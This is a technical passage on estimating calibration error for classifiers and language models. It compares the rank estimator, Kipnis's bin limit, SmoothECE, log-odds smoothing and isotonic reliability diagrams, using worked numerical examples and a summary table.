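where the total variation adds up every rise and fall of the gap across the scale. In the example with 1,000 answers, the gap falls steadily from +0.1 to −0.1, so its total variation is 0.2 and the shortfall is at most 0.0012. The bound is weak if the gap oscillates quickly, in keeping with their proof that no estimator works for every population. But even with 100 cycles between +0.2 and −0.2 and 2,000 answers, the rank estimate averages about 0.032. The true value is 0.040, and the bins from the histogram rules gave at most 0.007.

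The drawback is scatter. Using only neighboring pairs is like using the corrected estimate with two answers per bin, so there is little averaging. For a calibrated model, Chatterjee and Barber show that the standard deviation is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{E\bigl[Z^2(1-Z)^2\bigr]}{n}},$$

or 0.0058 for 1,000 evenly spread scores. In our example with a true error of 0.0033, the standard deviation is about 0.006, and roughly three tests in ten would give a negative result. The corrected estimate with ten bins has a standard deviation of 0.0017. The rank estimate would need about twelve times as many answers to match it. Chatterjee and Barber's favorable results on product reviews are averages over 100 samples, so they mainly show that the method has little bias.

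Piled-up scores cause no special difficulty, because the method uses only the order of the answers to pair them. For tied scores, Chatterjee and Barber put the tied answers in random order, or average over every possible order. The average has a simple form. If $m_j$ answers share the $j$-th distinct score, $\hat q_j$ is the corrected squared gap for that group and $\bar e_j$ is its mean error, the estimate is

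$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_j (m_j - 1)\,\hat q_j + \sum_j \bar e_j\,\bar e_{j+1}\right].$$

With few distinct values, the second sum is tiny and the rank estimate is almost the same as the corrected estimate with one group per value. For the seven stated confidences, the two estimates are 0.00199 and 0.00196. The heavy scatter also disappears, because the formula averages over all the pairs in each tied group.

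### A bin limit based on the power of a test

Kipnis chooses the number of bins by asking how small an error a test could reliably detect. Let $\varepsilon$ be the size of the smallest departure worth detecting and $\rho$ the highest acceptable sum of the rates of false alarms and missed departures. With $N$ bins, the signal-to-noise ratio is about $n\varepsilon^2/\sqrt{2N}$, so it falls as bins are added. The largest number of bins that still meets the target is

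$$N_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{n^2\varepsilon^4}{8\,\bigl[\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho/2)\bigr]^2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho/2)$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\rho/2$. For the earlier example, with $n = 5{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.127$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the normal value is 1.645 and the result is 303 bins.

Halving the departure $\varepsilon$ to 0.064 cuts the limit by a factor of 16, to 18 bins. That is too few to show the rapid oscillations in the example, so no number of bins would both reveal the departure and keep the guarantee.

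Kipnis's formula applies only to forecasts of continuous quantities, because it assumes that calibrated forecasts would have the same number of outcomes in every bin. For a language model's right-or-wrong answers, the relevant quantity is the accuracy in each bin, whose noise depends on the success rate there. One can still choose a target error first, but the number 303 and the formula's constant no longer apply.

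### Smoothing on the score scale

SmoothECE, a method by Błasiok and Nakkiran, replaces bins with a kernel, a weight that fades with distance. It spreads each answer's error over nearby scores, adds up the results, and measures the total area between the resulting curve and zero:

$$\int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (Y_i - Z_i)\,K_\sigma(t, Z_i)\right| dt.$$

$K_\sigma$ is a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the scale. The bandwidth $\sigma$ plays the same role as the bin width. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the method sets $\sigma$ equal to the resulting calibration error, so the evaluator does not have to choose it. A computer can find this value by repeatedly halving a search interval. The review also warns that a different kernel measure, with a fixed width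 of 0.01, has the same name.

The automatic bandwidth doesn't remove noise bias. A well-calibrated model has a small error, which leads to a narrow kernel and little averaging. For a calibrated model with 1,000 evenly spread scores, we calculate that SmoothECE averages about 0.03, roughly the same as the ordinary absolute estimate with ten equal-mass bins. This average falls in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many answers. SmoothECE does better in the example with a straight-line gap and a true absolute error of 0.050, averaging about 0.053, compared with 0.059 for ten bins.

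When scores pile up, the kernel mixes all the answers in a spike narrower than $\sigma$, much as one wide bin does. It can also mix neighboring atoms. For the seven stated confidences, SmoothECE selects a bandwidth of about 0.028, so the overconfidence at 100 partly cancels the underconfidence at 95. The resulting estimate is also 0.028, compared with 0.043 when each value has its own group.

Some users still set the bandwidth by hand. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) uses a bandwidth of 0.1 for a smoothed reliability diagram and finds that the diagram mostly agrees with the binned version. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) had to reduce its test data to 5,000 points for the smoothed diagrams because of memory constraints.

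Bandwidth matters for other kernel estimators too. Roelofs and colleagues tested one that sets its bandwidth with a standard formula. Of all their methods, it had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic ones. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues, 2024) derives a bias of order $1/n$ for a family of kernel estimators. The proof seems to leave out the error from averaging over unequal scores, which shrinks only if the bandwidth does.

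### Smoothing on the log-odds scale

Chidambaram and colleagues propose another kind of smoothing in *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024). They add random noise to each score's log-odds and measure the calibration of the noisy scores.

They add noise to the scores to stop tiny changes in them from causing large changes in the error. Suppose a model gives every answer a score of 0.5 and half of them are right, so its true error is zero. If the scores change to 0.501 for right answers and 0.499 for wrong ones, the true absolute error jumps to about 0.5. Noise much larger than this difference mixes the two groups again, so the smoothed error stays close to zero. For image classifiers, they found that the ordinary binned error closely tracked the smoothed one, so such jumps may be rare in practice.

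The evaluator still has to choose the size of the noise, which replaces the bin width. A fixed amount of noise blurs the middle of the scale much more than the ends. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a typical shift moves a score of 0.5 to 0.38 or 0.62, but a score of 0.99 only to 0.984 or 0.994. This suits scores that pile up near 0 and 1 if the gap changes quickly there. The noise also makes the scores slightly less reliable, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets a small positive error. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so stated confidences of 100 need a cap such as 99.9, and the result may depend on the cap.

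### Isotonic reliability diagrams

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) draws the reliability diagram with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. The algorithm sorts the answers by score and starts with each one in its own group. It then merges any group that is more accurate than the next higher-scoring group with that group, and repeats this until no such pair remains.

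For the twenty made-up answers, this produces four groups.

| Scores | Answers | Fitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 to 0.24 | 3 | 0.00 |
| 0.28 to 0.42 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.48 to 0.97 | 12 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.00 |

Each group appears as a horizontal line in the diagram. The groups act as bins whose number, width and position come from the data, so there is no bin width or bandwidth to choose. The average distance between the fitted accuracy and the individual scores is 0.15. This average still contains noise bias, because the curve is fitted to the same outcomes used to measure calibration. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) describes bands that show how far the curve of a calibrated forecast would typically deviate from the diagonal.

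The method depends only on the order of the scores, so clustering of scores near 1 doesn't affect the groups. It can also keep answers with the same score together. But like the sweep, it assumes that accuracy never falls as the score rises. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that isotonic regression gives suboptimal results when this assumption is false.

Isotonic regression understates the miscalibration in the seven stated confidences. Accuracy is 95% at a confidence of 90, 96.7% at 95 and 90% at 100. The drop in accuracy between 95 and 100 is about three standard errors, too large to dismiss as noise, but isotonic regression fits an accuracy of 95% to all three. This reduces the measured overconfidence at 100 from 10 points to 5, and the absolute error from 0.043 to 0.023.

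### The methods compared by type of score

| Method | Choice that remains | Continuous, spread-out scores | Scores piled up near 0 or 1 | Tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected binned estimate | Number of bins, which matters little | Little bias, moderate scatter | Works well with equal-mass bins | Works well with one group per value, if each has at least two answers |
| Monotone sweep | None | Works if accuracy clearly rises with the score | Same condition | Splits ties and can stop too early |
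| Rank estimator | None | Very little bias, large scatter | Same | Close to the corrected estimate with one group per value |
| Kipnis's bin limit | Smallest error to detect, and acceptable error rates | Only for forecasts of continuous quantities | Does not apply to right-or-wrong scores | Does not apply to right-or-wrong scores |
| SmoothECE | None by default | Noise bias remains for well-calibrated models | Blurs differences within a narrow spike | Mixes neighboring values |
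| Log-odds smoothing | Size of the noise | Blurs the middle of the scale most | Keeps fine detail near the ends | Needs a cap for scores of 0 and 1 |
| Isotonic diagram | None | Works if accuracy never falls; noise bias remains | Same, whatever the crowding | Keeps ties together, but hides any fall in accuracy |
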